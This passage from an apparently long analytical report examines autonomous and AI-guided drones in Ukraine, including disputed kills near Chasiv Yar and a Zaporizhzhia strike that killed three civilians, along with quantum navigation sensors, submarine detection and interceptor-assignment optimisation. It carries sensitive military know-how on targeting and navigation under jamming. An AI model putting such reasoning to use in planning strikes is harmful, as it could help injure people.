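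Bondar's two claims are consistent. If each attempt has a 15% chance of a hit and the attempts are independent, eight or nine drones have about a 75% chance of at least one hit, the same as one guided drone. But neither set of figures comes from a trial in which the same crews attacked the same targets with and without guidance. Crews may well keep guided drones for targets that suit the guidance, such as a lone vehicle on an open road. One interviewee told Air Force Times that camouflage also defeats much automatic targeting. Guidance seems likely to improve hit rates substantially, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

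People also sometimes cite the figures to justify more autonomy than they support. The figures measure how often a drone reaches its target, and lock-on alone can improve that. Letting the drone choose the target helps in fewer cases, when the link fails before the pilot has found a target or when there are more drones than pilots.

### The "Terminator" test near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026 New Scientist reported that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers with no human in the loop. Its headline, reproduced in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), presents this as fact. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the attack to around mid-2024, near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and traces the claim to a single source, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy.

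In his more detailed account in RBC-Ukraine's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"*, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to the front line in about ten minutes, then switched to a mode called "Terminator", in which they searched a set area and attacked what they found. They sent back no video. Pilots later flew ordinary reconnaissance drones over the area and found a destroyed truck and dead Russian soldiers. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* reports only "a couple" of dead soldiers.

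The bodies show that soldiers died there, but artillery or piloted drones could have killed them, since both were constantly attacking Chasiv Yar. Pictures taken just before the test, or showing fragments of the quadcopters beside the truck, would make the claim much stronger, but nobody has published either. Nobody has said how many of the ten drones hit anything, or whether any attacked the wrong target.

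Kokhanovskyy now runs Aero Center, which is developing interceptor drones, so he could gain from publicity. But he described the test as a one-off that the army never adopted, which does little to promote his company. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and would have reason to keep quiet even if it happened. Both Small Wars Journal and RBC-Ukraine write that Ukraine bans AI from the final stage of an attack. The ban can't cover steering, because drones lock on and follow targets automatically over the last metres, according to a Ukrainian major cited in RBC-Ukraine's summary of an Ars Technica report. It presumably covers the decision to strike, which the major said a person always makes. The test is technically plausible, but the claim that it killed people is based on one man's inference.

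The accounts also differ on what the drones were set to attack. RBC-Ukraine describes the target as any enemy object in the area, while the Oxford Internet Institute's summary describes drones set to destroy "anything in a given area". In the second version, the software did not need to tell Russians from Ukrainians or soldiers from civilians, and whoever drew the boundary had assumed that everyone inside it was an enemy. Smith calls such an area a geofenced kill zone in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*.

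### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Three days earlier, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) had reported a warning from Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, that Russian forces were using an autonomous version of the Molniya drone there in large numbers.

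Homeland Security News Wire reports that the drone had an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna, so Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself throughout. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of The New York Times' investigation, adds that it flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.

This is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio, but weak evidence that it chose a target. As Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone without an antenna could be following a programmed route. It could also be trailing an optical fibre, as some Molniyas do, although investigators would probably have noticed the spool. The camera and computer may have been used only for navigation, since a drone can find its way by comparing the ground below with stored pictures.

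On 24 August, The New York Times published its own, more specific finding that operators directed the drone to that petrol station and the software picked the object to hit on arrival, probably propane tanks. Ukrainian specialists based this on an unencrypted computer that held images of the terrain and code showing which kinds of object the system had learned to recognise and attack. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, also stresses that the code was readable. The code is much better evidence than the antenna, because a drone that only follows a route does not need a list of targets. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the system as a pre-programmed tool, trained in virtual reality to follow particular objects.

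Some gaps remain in the evidence. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two drones that had failed to explode in other attacks, but the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its module, but this confirms only the hardware, and no independent expert has published an analysis of the code. Nvidia does not sell the module in Russia, but *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that it is available from resellers. The point of impact doesn't help either, because the drone hit the wall of a neighbouring building. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* quotes Bondar calling the attack the first documented case of its kind, but in Rzeczpospolita's account she says this holds if the findings are confirmed.

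By the newspaper's account, people had a larger part in the attack than "fully autonomous" suggests, because someone chose a petrol station in a city. If the station was the target, a person selected it and the software only chose where to strike it. If the target was a propane tank, the software selected it and the weapon was autonomous. The usual definitions do not settle whether a target is a whole site or one object within it. In either case, no one checked the target just before the strike. A pilot watching the video could have seen people at the station and turned away, although a crew that had chosen a petrol station might not have.

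The choice of a petrol station looks deliberate rather than a software error. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Beskrestnov says that another AI-guided model, the V2U, attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May. Fuel tanks would suit a trial because they are large, stationary and standard in shape.

Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that a Molniya shot down over the city carried a circuit meant to blow it up when someone opened the cover. Investigators may therefore have less to examine the next time a drone is shot down.

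### Groups of drones

A group of drones is a swarm only if each drone adjusts what it does to what the others are doing. Suppose ten drones find ten trucks and each picks one at random. On average they will hit only about 6.5 different trucks, because several will choose the same one. One long-established way to avoid this is for each drone to calculate its distance from every truck and broadcast the results as bids, so that each truck goes to the lowest bidder. If a drone crashes, the others bid again for its target. This coordination doesn't require machine learning, though finding the trucks might.

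Coordination between drones requires messages, and a jammer can block radio between drones just as it blocks radio to a pilot. The V2U's designers seem to have found a partial way round jamming. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, which draws on Ukrainian analysis of intercepted drones, says that V2Us lack the parts needed for operator control, select their own targets and coordinate in groups by visual markings. A camera that recognises the markings on a neighbouring drone's wing can help a drone keep formation, but sharing out targets that way would be much harder.

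Armies have demonstrated only modest coordination between drones. In August 2025 the Snake Island Institute judged that Russian systems were still mainly operator-driven, despite claims of swarm AI. The following month, The Wall Street Journal reported that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than a hundred times to coordinate small groups of drones, typically three. Published accounts describe the ten quadcopters at Chasiv Yar, often called a swarm, as searching the same area, but mention no coordination between them. The six drones at Zaporizhzhia could have stayed together simply because they had the same route in memory.

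Aero Center has announced a more ambitious system, ALITA, which would have 64 interceptors on 16 launch platforms, flying at up to 450 km/h. Two people would be in charge, and an operator would give the final command each time. If all 64 interceptors were in the air at once, each of the two would be responsible for 32. RBC-Ukraine expected the system to be ready in October 2026.

### Fewer lost drones, and people the software can't recognise

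The military case for onboard guidance is strong. Fewer drones crash short of the target, so an army needs fewer drones and fewer flights. Pilots are also targets, as the Russian team at Borysivka was, and their transmissions can reveal where they are. Onboard guidance protects them by letting them hand over control early, switch off the transmitter and move. If the drone selects its own target, a pilot need not transmit at all after launch.

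The difficulty is greatest when the target is a person. The law of war protects civilians, soldiers too badly wounded to fight, and soldiers who surrender, but a detector trained on the class "person" gives them the same label as anyone else. Developers can add a class for soldiers, but muddy, similar uniforms are hard to tell apart. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, an interviewee recalls software classifying a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, and the developers kept a person in charge of the final decision, more for safety than for ethical reasons.

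Better cameras would help a drone recognise uniforms, but they would help less with the wounded, because a man lying still in a ditch may be unconscious or may be aiming a rifle. Surrender is harder still because it requires a response. A soldier drops his weapon, raises his hands and waits to see whether the other side has understood. Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones this way, which worked because a pilot was watching and could hold off and show them where to walk. A drone with no link would need to recognise the gesture from above, in bad light, and have some way of answering it.

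Lock-on has a milder version of the same problem. If the link is down and the target raises his hands in the last ten seconds, nobody can call off the attack. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and it may be in the air for longer than that. The pilot of a lock-on drone has also seen the target moments before, which a gunner usually hasn't.

Commanders could limit autonomous drones to attacking military vehicles in places that civilians have left. That would avoid many mistakes, but a truck may be carrying the wounded, and civilians sometimes return to their homes. A target profile that lists only objects, such as the propane tanks that the drone at Zaporizhzhia was probably looking for, does not protect people nearby.

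## Quantum sensors for navigation and detection

A jammer that cuts a drone's radio link can often block its satellite navigation too. Signals from GNSS, the family of satellite systems that includes GPS, travel about 20,000 km and arrive so faint that a small transmitter nearby can drown them out. A more sophisticated transmitter can imitate them and make a receiver calculate a false position, which engineers call spoofing. TechRadar's *Quantum sensors just survived GPS-denied tests across three military systems* reports about 978,000 jamming events worldwide in the first three months of 2026. Armed forces therefore want to navigate without any outside signal, and several are testing quantum sensors for this. Some analysts also expect quantum sensors to find submarines and stealth aircraft, but the evidence for that is far weaker.

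### Why position errors grow without satellites

The usual backup is an inertial navigation system. Its accelerometers measure acceleration, its gyroscopes measure rotation, and a computer adds up the acceleration to get speed and the speed to get distance. Nobody can jam it, but it adds up its errors as well. If an accelerometer has a constant bias *b*, the speed is wrong by *bt* after a time *t*, and the position is wrong by about

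½*bt*².

An accelerometer bias of one-thousandth of *g* (the acceleration due to gravity) produces a position error of ½ × 0.0098 × 600² metres, or about 1.8 km, after ten minutes. A bias a hundred times smaller reduces the error to about 18 metres.

On journeys of an hour or more, the formula overstates the effect of accelerometer bias, because the computer recalculates the direction of gravity from its estimated position, which counteracts the error. Gyroscope errors then matter more. A gyroscope that drifts by 0.01 degrees an hour adds roughly a kilometre of error every hour.

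Engineers can build sensors with less bias, or they can periodically correct the estimated position against a natural feature that an enemy can't change. Quantum devices could help with both, but correction is closer to military use, mainly as magnetic navigation.

### Magnetic navigation, step by step

Muradoğlu, Johnsson and colleagues (2025) explain the method in detail in *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS*. They all work for Q-CTRL, an Australian company that develops such systems. The Earth's core produces a magnetic field of 25,000 to 65,000 nanotesla, and magnetised rocks in the crust add variations of 10 to 100 nanotesla over a few kilometres. These variations are stable, and geologists have mapped many of them.

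The first step is to measure the magnetic field with a quantum magnetometer. A laser aligns the spins of rubidium atoms in a small glass cell, and the spins then wobble at a rate proportional to the surrounding field. In one common form of rubidium, the rate is about 7 cycles per second for each nanotesla, so a variation of 10 nanotesla shifts a rate of roughly 350,000 cycles per second by 70 cycles per second. Q-CTRL's sensor weighs about 70 grams. A minimal system, including electronics and a second magnetometer, takes up 4.2 litres.

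Next, software has to remove the aircraft's own magnetic field, which can be 100 to 1,000 times as strong as the variations on the map. Some steel parts are permanent magnets, other parts become magnetised by the Earth's field, and electrical equipment adds its own field. The second magnetometer, an ordinary one, measures the field's direction so that the software can estimate how the interference changes as the aircraft turns. Pilots traditionally calibrated the software by flying a set pattern of rolls and turns beforehand.

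AI can do part of the filtering. Wenting He, again relying mainly on the vendor SandboxAQ, presents AI filtering as an alternative to physical shielding. Developers typically record flights with satellite navigation switched on, so they know where the aircraft was and what field the map gives there. They then train a neural network to predict, from the aircraft's movements and electrical currents, how the measured field will differ from the mapped one. In use, the software subtracts that prediction from the measurement. If the crew later loads steel cargo, the prediction may be wrong. Partly for this reason, Q-CTRL uses a physical model of the aircraft and updates it during the flight, so magnetic navigation doesn't depend on AI.

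The software then compares the cleaned signal with a magnetic map. One reading isn't enough to fix a position, because the same value occurs all along a contour line. Over the last 20 km, for example, the field might have risen by 40 nanotesla, fallen by 60 and risen again. The inertial system has recorded the shape of the track fairly well, even if the recorded location is wrong. The software shifts the track across the map until the predicted rises and falls match the measured ones.

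The best match gives a position fix, which the software uses to correct the inertial system. A statistical filter repeats this correction throughout the journey and gives less weight to matches where the local pattern varies little. The error still grows between good fixes, but each fix reduces it.

### What the flight trials measured

In February 2025 Q-CTRL flew a Cessna for more than 6,700 km near Griffith, Australia. The researchers used satellite positions to measure the errors, and compared magnetic navigation with a high-grade inertial system that also received speed data. These are the company's own results:

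| Flight | Speed data | Inertial error | Error with magnetic navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 km at 1,100 m | Airspeed | 19.3 km | 515 m |
| 365 km at 1,100 m | Velocity in three dimensions | 319 m | 22 m |
| 420 km at 1,100 m, sensor outside the cabin | Velocity in three dimensions | 5.1 km | 112 m |
| 580 km at 4,900–5,500 m, sensor outside the cabin | Airspeed | 40 km | 2 km |
| 300 km at 4,600–5,800 m | Airspeed | 40 km | 2 km |

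The 22-metre result is a poor guide to performance under jamming. Muradoğlu and colleagues write "complete GNSS denial" only for flights with airspeed data, which suggests that the three-dimensional velocity data came from satellites. With airspeed data alone, the errors were 0.5 to 2 km. Over 365 km, the conventional system with good velocity data had a smaller error (319 metres) than the magnetic system with airspeed data (515 metres).

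The conventional system also did surprisingly badly with airspeed data. Its listed gyroscope errors correspond to roughly a kilometre of drift an hour, and a Cessna covers 365 km in well under three hours, so they would explain less than about 3 km of the 19 km error. Wind may explain much of the error, because airspeed is speed through the air, not over the ground. If so, the 38-fold improvement is due as much to the weak baseline as to the magnetometer. A position estimate with a 515-metre error would still be very useful to a crew with no satellite signal.

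The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, has since reported a longer flight over water. DefenseScoop's *DIU, Honeywell Aerospace flight-test quantum sensing technology for aircraft navigation* says that in June 2026 an Embraer 170 jet flew from Puget Sound to southern Alaska and back, spending 4 hours and 23 minutes over the ocean without GPS. DIU said magnetic navigation improved position accuracy by 89% compared with "traditional backup navigation methods". If that means the error fell by 89%, a 10 km error would become 1.1 km, but DIU gave no figure in metres. According to Airforce Technology's *US DIU quantum sensing flight test advances GPS-free aircraft navigation*, the older methods included radar mapping and visual cues, which are of little use over open sea. The result is not independent, because DIU runs the programme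 with Honeywell, which developed the prototype. They plan a test on a C-17 military transport later in 2026.

SandboxAQ's system has flown more widely. In 2024 a C-17 used it as its main method of navigation, according to Joint Base Charleston's *JB Charleston demos real-time Quantum Magnetic Navigation technology* (2024). Acubed, an Airbus subsidiary, then flew it for 150 hours across the United States. Notebookcheck reports that its position error stayed within the two nautical miles that US rules allow en route, and within 0.34 miles 64% of the time.

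### Maps, height and cost

Magnetic patterns become weaker and less detailed with height. A pattern that repeats every 10 km keeps about half its ground-level strength at 1,100 metres but less than 3% at 5,800 metres, which is consistent with the larger errors on Q-CTRL's high flights. The patterns are also often weaker over water. Public global maps show details no smaller than about 3 km and cover the oceans poorly, and some of the surveys behind them predate satellite navigation. Australia's good national maps helped Q-CTRL, but an air force can't easily map enemy territory, because a survey aircraft would have to fly back and forth over it. A severe solar storm can also hide the pattern for a time, and Muradoğlu and colleagues say the system still needs testing during the hard manoeuvres that military aircraft make.

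An error of several hundred metres is small enough for keeping an aircraft on its route but too large for hitting a building. A weapon that used magnetic navigation to cross a jammed area would need a camera or another sensor for the final approach, and it might also use the kind of target-selecting software already on some drones.

Price will determine which drones carry these sensors. New Atlas' *Quantum compass takes flight on Northrop's Lumberjack drone* reports a test of SandboxAQ's system on an aircraft whose airframe costs an estimated $75,000 to $100,000. Makers of much cheaper attack drones may prefer to navigate by camera, although cameras work poorly over the sea or in fog. Star tracking is another alternative, and Draper, a US engineering company, reports preliminary errors below 30 metres for its system in more than 30 hours of day and night flight. Thick cloud above the aircraft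 would block the stars but not the magnetic field, so the two methods could complement each other.

### Cold atoms and gravity maps

A cold-atom accelerometer tackles the bias itself. Lasers cool a cloud of rubidium atoms almost to absolute zero and release it. Three laser pulses then split each atom's quantum wave into two paths, redirect them and bring them together again. If the device accelerates relative to the falling atoms, the two parts of the wave end up out of step by

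φ = *kaT*²,

where *a* is the acceleration, *T* is the time between pulses and *k* depends on the laser's wavelength. The shift φ determines how many atoms end up in each of two states, which a detector counts. No spring or other moving part can wear or stretch, so the bias stays very small.

With 20 milliseconds between pulses, gravity alone shifts the waves by about 10,000 cycles. The atom count shows the position within a cycle but not which cycle. Engineers therefore add an ordinary accelerometer, which follows fast movements and identifies the cycle, and use the atoms to correct its slow drift. Doubling the time between pulses makes the measurement four times as sensitive, but the atoms then fall further and vibration has longer to disturb them.

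There is little public evidence that these devices improve navigation. Boeing's *Beyond GPS* (2025) describes a flight test in which a quantum inertial unit worked much as its maker, AOSense, had predicted. *Space Force launches X-37B carrying quantum and comms experiments* (Albon, 2025) reports that the US military also put a quantum inertial sensor on the X-37B, an uncrewed spaceplane that took off in August 2025. DIU's *Advancing Quantum Sensing for the DoD* (2025), published before the launch, calls it the first "strategic grade" quantum inertial sensor in space but gives no performance figures.

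The same atoms can measure small differences in gravity, which ships can match to a map, as aircraft do with magnetism. Gravity suits ships because they move slowly and satellites have mapped it across the oceans. In March 2026 Q-CTRL tested this on a 29-metre vessel in the Coral Sea, off north-eastern Australia. *GNSS-free quantum gravity-aided navigation and fine-scale marine surveying* (Everitt, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that after 83 km and about six hours, the inertial system alone was 26 km off and showed the ship running aground. With gravity matching, the error stayed at about one nautical mile (1.85 km) for the first 70 km and ended at about 4 km, some 6.3 times smaller than without it.

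The company's publicity was more favourable, with Q-CTRL (2026) claiming an accuracy of one nautical mile "over the mission duration" and a tenfold advantage over conventional backups. The inertial system was also a weak baseline, because it drifted by more than two nautical miles an hour, while engineers usually expect about one from equipment sold as "navigation-grade". The navigation result covers a single 83 km segment.

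In *Quantum Gravimeter Provides GPS Backup on Australian Ship*, Pultarova describes an earlier trial that ran for 144 hours without GPS on an Australian naval vessel. But Everitt and colleagues, who work for the same company, write that nobody had previously reported a field trial of truly satellite-free navigation with a quantum gravimeter. The earlier trial may therefore show that the sensor kept working, rather than that it guided the ship.

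Gravity navigation can work without a quantum sensor. In 1998 and 1999, the submarine USS Memphis used conventional gravity instruments to correct its position for four days without satellite fixes. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the best conventional gravimeters still outperform their quantum sensor in surveys, but they hope theirs will stay accurate for longer. In a 56-hour laboratory test, the atoms cut long-term drift about 70-fold, which could matter on a submarine that stays submerged for weeks. Q-CTRL has yet to show this endurance at sea and lists a trial of several weeks as its first priority.

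The satellite gravity map of the Coral Sea limited accuracy more than the sensor did. The gravimeter picked up features about 300 metres wide, while nearly all the detail in the map is coarser than 11 km. An error of one metre per second in the ship's eastward speed changes the gravity reading by about 14 milligal (a milligal is roughly a millionth of *g*), which is as large as many of the features used for matching. In rough water, the ship repeatedly tilted further than the sensor's stabilising mount could follow, though the sensor also worked with the mount locked. The sensor's readings differed between runs by about 6 milligal in a van at 100 km/h, compared with less than 1 at sea. The sensor head takes up about 30 litres and also needs a rack of lasers and electronics, so the system is still too large for a small drone.

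### Quantum clocks

GNSS also supplies the accurate time that radars and radios need to work together. If the signal is lost, a good clock can keep equipment synchronised until it returns, though it can't give a ship its position. A clock that runs fast by one part in 100 billion gains 0.86 microseconds a day, in which light travels about 260 metres. For a clock a thousand times more accurate, the distance is 26 centimetres. Optical clocks can do better still, because they count the oscillations of light, which are tens of thousands of times faster than the microwaves used in most atomic clocks. However, it is difficult to make their lasers robust enough to work outside a laboratory. Optica's *Taking quantum to sea from cold atoms to cold seas* lists an optical clock among the technologies that a British project still plans to test at sea.

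According to TechRadar, Saab UK, Aquark Technologies and the Royal Navy used independent quantum timing sources to keep several Giraffe 1X radars working together. The engineers deliberately introduced timing errors, and the network recovered once they restored synchronisation. The trial showed that the equipment works together, but it was a mild test of the clocks. Two radars whose clocks differ by a millisecond will place an aircraft flying at 300 metres a second only 30 centimetres apart, and a good quartz clock can stay within a millisecond for days. Locating an enemy transmitter by comparing when its signal reaches different receivers is much more demanding, because each nanosecond of timing error corresponds to 30 centimetres of distance.

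### Could quantum sensors make the oceans transparent?

Ferrazzini (2025), in *Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics*, predicts that quantum sensing will make it possible to track submarines with unprecedented precision, and notes that NATO's quantum strategy prioritises undersea detection. Wenting He is more cautious, saying that quantum magnetometers and gravimeters could improve the detection of stealthy equipment. Missile submarines deter attack by being hard to find, so a government that expected to lose them might be tempted to fire first.

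Distance is the main obstacle to detecting submarines magnetically. A steel submarine acts roughly like a bar magnet, whose field falls with the cube of distance. If a large boat has a magnetic moment of 100,000 ampere-square-metres, a plausible order of magnitude, the field along its axis is about 0.16 nanotesla at 500 metres, 0.02 at one kilometre and 0.00002 at ten. A sensor therefore has to be 1,000 times as sensitive to detect the submarine from ten times as far away.

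Background magnetic fields at sea make it unrealistic to detect this submarine from about 6 km, even though Q-CTRL's magnetometer is sensitive enough in theory, with a noise level of about 0.00008 nanotesla over one second. Salt water conducts electricity, so waves moving through the Earth's magnetic field can produce a field of about a nanotesla near the surface, which weakens with height. Rocks on the seabed add their own pattern, and currents in the upper atmosphere change the field by about 100 nanotesla over a day. A more sensitive magnetometer also measures these background fields more precisely. Subtracting the readings of two sensors removes much of the background they share, but the submarine's effect on the difference falls with the fourth power of distance, faster than its effect on a single sensor. Anti-submarine aircraft have carried atomic magnetometers for decades and typically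 detect submarines from hundreds of metres away.

Detecting submarines by gravity is even less promising, because a submerged submarine weighs the same as the water it displaces. The uneven distribution of its mass produces only a faint signal. For a 10,000-tonne boat whose centre of mass is half a metre below the centre of the displaced water, the signal 100 metres away is about 0.00007 milligal. The Coral Sea gravimeter's readings varied by 0.67 milligal, about 10,000 times as much. Heavy machinery at one end of the hull would strengthen the signal, but it would still be far smaller than that variation.

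AI could help navies find submarines by combining weak evidence from sonar, magnetometers, satellites and underwater drones, but this is more plausible in narrow waters than in the open ocean. If each magnetometer could detect a submarine within one kilometre, 25 of them would cover a strait 50 km wide, while covering a million square kilometres of open ocean would take more than 300,000. Searching a larger area would also produce more false alarms. Software that checks a million patches of sea a day and is wrong about one in 10,000 would report 100 submarines a day that aren't there. Quantum sensors may well help to guard a strait or confirm a contact that sonar has already found, but there is little reason to expect them to expose submarines across the open ocean.

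### Stealth aircraft and quantum radar

A stealth aircraft is even harder to detect magnetically, because it contains much less steel and air defences need to detect it from much further away. Even if we generously assume a magnetic moment of 1,000 ampere-square-metres, its field at 10 km would be about 400 times weaker than the noise in Q-CTRL's sensor.

Quantum radar, which once looked like a better answer, would create pairs of entangled microwave signals, send one signal from each pair towards the target and keep the other. Comparing the echo with the stored signal should help to separate the echo from background noise, even though the journey destroys the entanglement. In 2016 a Chinese state company, China Electronics Technology Group, claimed to have detected targets at 100 km this way, but outside physicists doubted the claim.

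Interest fell because the theoretical benefit is small and hard to obtain. In the standard theory, the quantum method is equivalent to increasing the signal strength by at most about four times. The strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so this would extend the range by only about 40%. A conventional radar can get the same improvement by transmitting four times the power.

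The quantum advantage also disappears unless the outgoing signal is so weak that it has less than one photon (a particle of light or microwaves) for each independent part of the signal. At a typical radar frequency and bandwidth, that means emitting less than a millionth of a billionth of a watt, while large surveillance radars emit kilowatts. The radar would also have to store the other half of each pair almost without loss until the echo returned, and match the two without knowing the target's distance in advance.

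In 2019 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that quantum radar would not give the US military a better capability. Ferrazzini still lists quantum radar as a way to find submarines, although microwaves fade within centimetres in seawater. Low-frequency radar, which air defences already have, is a more practical way to detect stealth aircraft. Stealth shaping works less well against it because its wavelengths can be as long as parts of the aircraft.

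## Quantum computers for military planning and machine learning

Once sensors detect a group of incoming missiles, the defenders must decide which interceptor to fire at which missile. Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem and have worked on it since the 1950s. Companies that sell quantum computing often present this problem as a job for their machines, along with routing convoys and loading aircraft. Each task requires choosing a good plan from an enormous number of combinations.

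### Assigning interceptors to missiles

Let V_j be the damage that missile *j* threatens and p_ij the chance that interceptor *i* stops it. Let x_ij be 1 if the defenders assign interceptor *i* to missile *j*, and 0 if they don't. They want to minimise the expected damage,

Σ_j V_j Π_i (1 − p_ij)^x_ij.

The product is the chance that missile *j* gets past every interceptor sent against it, assuming interceptors succeed or fail independently. Suppose two missiles threaten damage of 10 and 6, and each of two interceptors has a 70% chance of stopping either. Firing one at each missile leaves expected damage of 10 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.3 = 4.8. Firing both at the first leaves 10 × 0.3² + 6 = 6.9.

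With 20 interceptors and 10 missiles, there are 10²⁰ possible assignments, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. A competent programmer would use a faster method. If the interceptors are identical, the defenders can send each one in turn to the missile where it prevents the most additional damage. In the small example, the first interceptor prevents 7 units of damage at the first missile or 4.2 at the second, so it goes to the first. The next interceptor would prevent only another 2.1 there, so it goes to the second missile. This rule always finds the best assignment for identical interceptors, and it takes about 200 comparisons for the larger problem.

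The rule can fail when interceptors differ, for example by using the only long-range interceptor on a missile that a short-range one could also have reached. Solvers then use methods such as branch-and-bound, which calculates the best result that a family of assignments could achieve and discards the family if that result is worse than a solution already found. In 2007 Ahuja, Kumar, Jha and Orlin reported exact solutions to problems with 80 weapons and 80 targets, which have more than 10¹⁵⁰ possible assignments. To be useful, a quantum computer has to beat solvers like these, not just a machine that tries every combination.

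### How a quantum processor would tackle it

Programmers first have to turn the problem into one about qubits. In the small example, let *a* be 1 if the first interceptor goes to the first missile and 0 if it goes to the second, and let *b* do the same for the other interceptor. The expected damage then multiplies out to

10.54 − 5.74*a* − 5.74*b* + 7.84*ab*.

Setting one variable to 1 and the other to 0 gives 4.8, and setting both to 1 gives 6.9, as before. Each variable becomes a qubit. The −5.74 becomes a pull on each qubit towards 1, and the 7.84 becomes a coupling that raises the energy when both are 1. The lowest-energy state is then the best assignment.

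Larger problems are much harder to encode. With 20 interceptors and 10 missiles, the usual method needs a qubit for each pair, or 200 in all, plus a penalty for sending one interceptor to two missiles. Each missile's product expands into about a million terms, many of which involve large groups of qubits. Most hardware couples qubits only in pairs, so programmers have to simplify the formula or add more qubits.

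A quantum annealer starts with all its qubits in an equal superposition, which is the lowest-energy state of a simple starting field. It gradually weakens that field and strengthens the pulls and couplings that represent the problem. If the change is slow enough and there is no noise, the qubits stay in the lowest-energy state and end up in the best assignment. The required time depends on the gap between the lowest energy and the next lowest. In hard problems, that gap can shrink exponentially as the problem grows, making the annealing time impractical. The Canadian company D-Wave sells annealers with more than 4,000 qubits, but each qubit connects directly to only about 20 others, so representing one variable may require a chain of qubits.

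General-purpose quantum computers can run QAOA, the quantum approximate optimisation algorithm, which alternates two operations. The first shifts the phase (roughly, the timing of a wave) of each assignment's weight in proportion to the expected damage. The second mixes the weights of assignments that differ in one qubit, and the phases determine which weights grow and which cancel. After several rounds, a measurement yields one assignment. An ordinary computer averages the damage over many runs, adjusts the size of the shifts and starts again. More rounds can improve the answer, but on today's machines they also add noise.

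Grover's algorithm (1996) has a proven but limited advantage. Each round marks the assignments that leave less than a chosen amount of damage and increases their weight. To find one good assignment among *N*, it needs about 0.8√*N* rounds, or roughly 8 billion for the 20-interceptor problem. At a thousandth of a second per round, the search would take about three months. Because the rounds have to run one after another, splitting the work among 100 machines would make it only ten times faster. No quantum algorithm can search an unstructured list in substantially fewer steps. Quantum versions of branch-and-bound exploit structure, but they also generally offer no more than about a square-root speedup, which slow error-corrected hardware can easily cancel.

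The best evidence for quantum optimisation comes from the search for sequences with low autocorrelation, which radar designers use to make sharp pulses. In 2024 Shaydulin and colleagues simulated this search with up to 40 qubits and found that the running time of QAOA combined with a Grover-like step should grow more slowly than that of the best known classical method. Large quantum computers could therefore one day outperform classical ones on some hard problems. However, the researchers obtained this result largely by simulating qubits on ordinary computers, and it doesn't necessarily apply to planning problems involving missiles or convoys.

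Even a perfect optimiser depends on its inputs. If the second missile in the small example is a decoy, firing one interceptor at each missile leaves expected damage of 3, while firing both at the real one leaves 0.9. Defenders therefore gain more from identifying the decoy than from a faster calculation.

### Convoys, supply trucks and helicopters

The most specific military claims come from Q-CTRL, the company behind the magnetic-navigation flights. It used IBM quantum computers to plan routes for the Australian Army during Talisman Sabre, a joint exercise. The plan covered 5,000 vehicles in 50 convoys, and the calculation used 85 qubits and accounted for which roads were open and how congestion changed over time. The computer was scheduling convoys that averaged 100 vehicles each, a far smaller problem than routing 5,000 vehicles separately. If each qubit represented one yes-or-no choice,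 the problem would also have been small for commercial solvers, which routinely handle thousands of such choices.

Q-CTRL's announcement includes no result from a classical solver (one that runs on an ordinary computer) for the same convoys. The company also describes work on missile defence, loading transport aircraft and aircraft production, the last of which used 98 qubits. In the announcement, an official from the US Missile Defense Agency predicts that quantum optimisation will give commanders a measurable advantage, but the announcement includes no measurement of one. Q-CTRL expects quantum advantage in these four applications between 2027 and 2029, which implies it has not achieved it yet. Its claim of a 3,000-fold speed-up concerns materials research, not planning.

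Singapore's armed forces are at an earlier stage. In July 2026 they announced work with IBM on planning drone missions and routing supply trucks, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore military explores quantum computing for mission, logistics planning*. Guo Jinghua, an officer, said that useful results were still some years away and that the military wanted engineers who understood the technology. He added that supplying 50 locations with 20 trucks allows a quintillion combinations of routes. As with the interceptors, this number overstates the difficulty, because routing software discards most bad routes without examining each one.

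Singapore's air force already has a faster way to plan some missions. The Straits Times' *RSAF trials new tools at Exercise Wallaby* describes an AI-enabled system that suggests helicopter routes, with a person approving the plan. It cuts planning time to 20 minutes, from the two hours that two or three planners needed with paper maps. The example shows that armed forces can still gain a lot from ordinary computers.

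Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory, surveyed the field in 2020 and considered optimisation and quantum neural networks as possible defence uses. In 2022 the ministry acquired a small photonic quantum computer from ORCA Computing for research. The survey did not test a quantum computer against a classical solver, and neither Q-CTRL's announcement nor Singapore's reports such a test in which the quantum computer did better.

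### Quantum machine learning and the cost of loading data

Quantum machine learning replaces part of a model with a quantum circuit. In a typical design, the program encodes the data in the states of qubits and applies a series of operations with adjustable settings. Measurements then give a score, such as the probability that an image shows a drone. An ordinary computer compares the scores with the correct answers and changes the settings, much as in conventional training.

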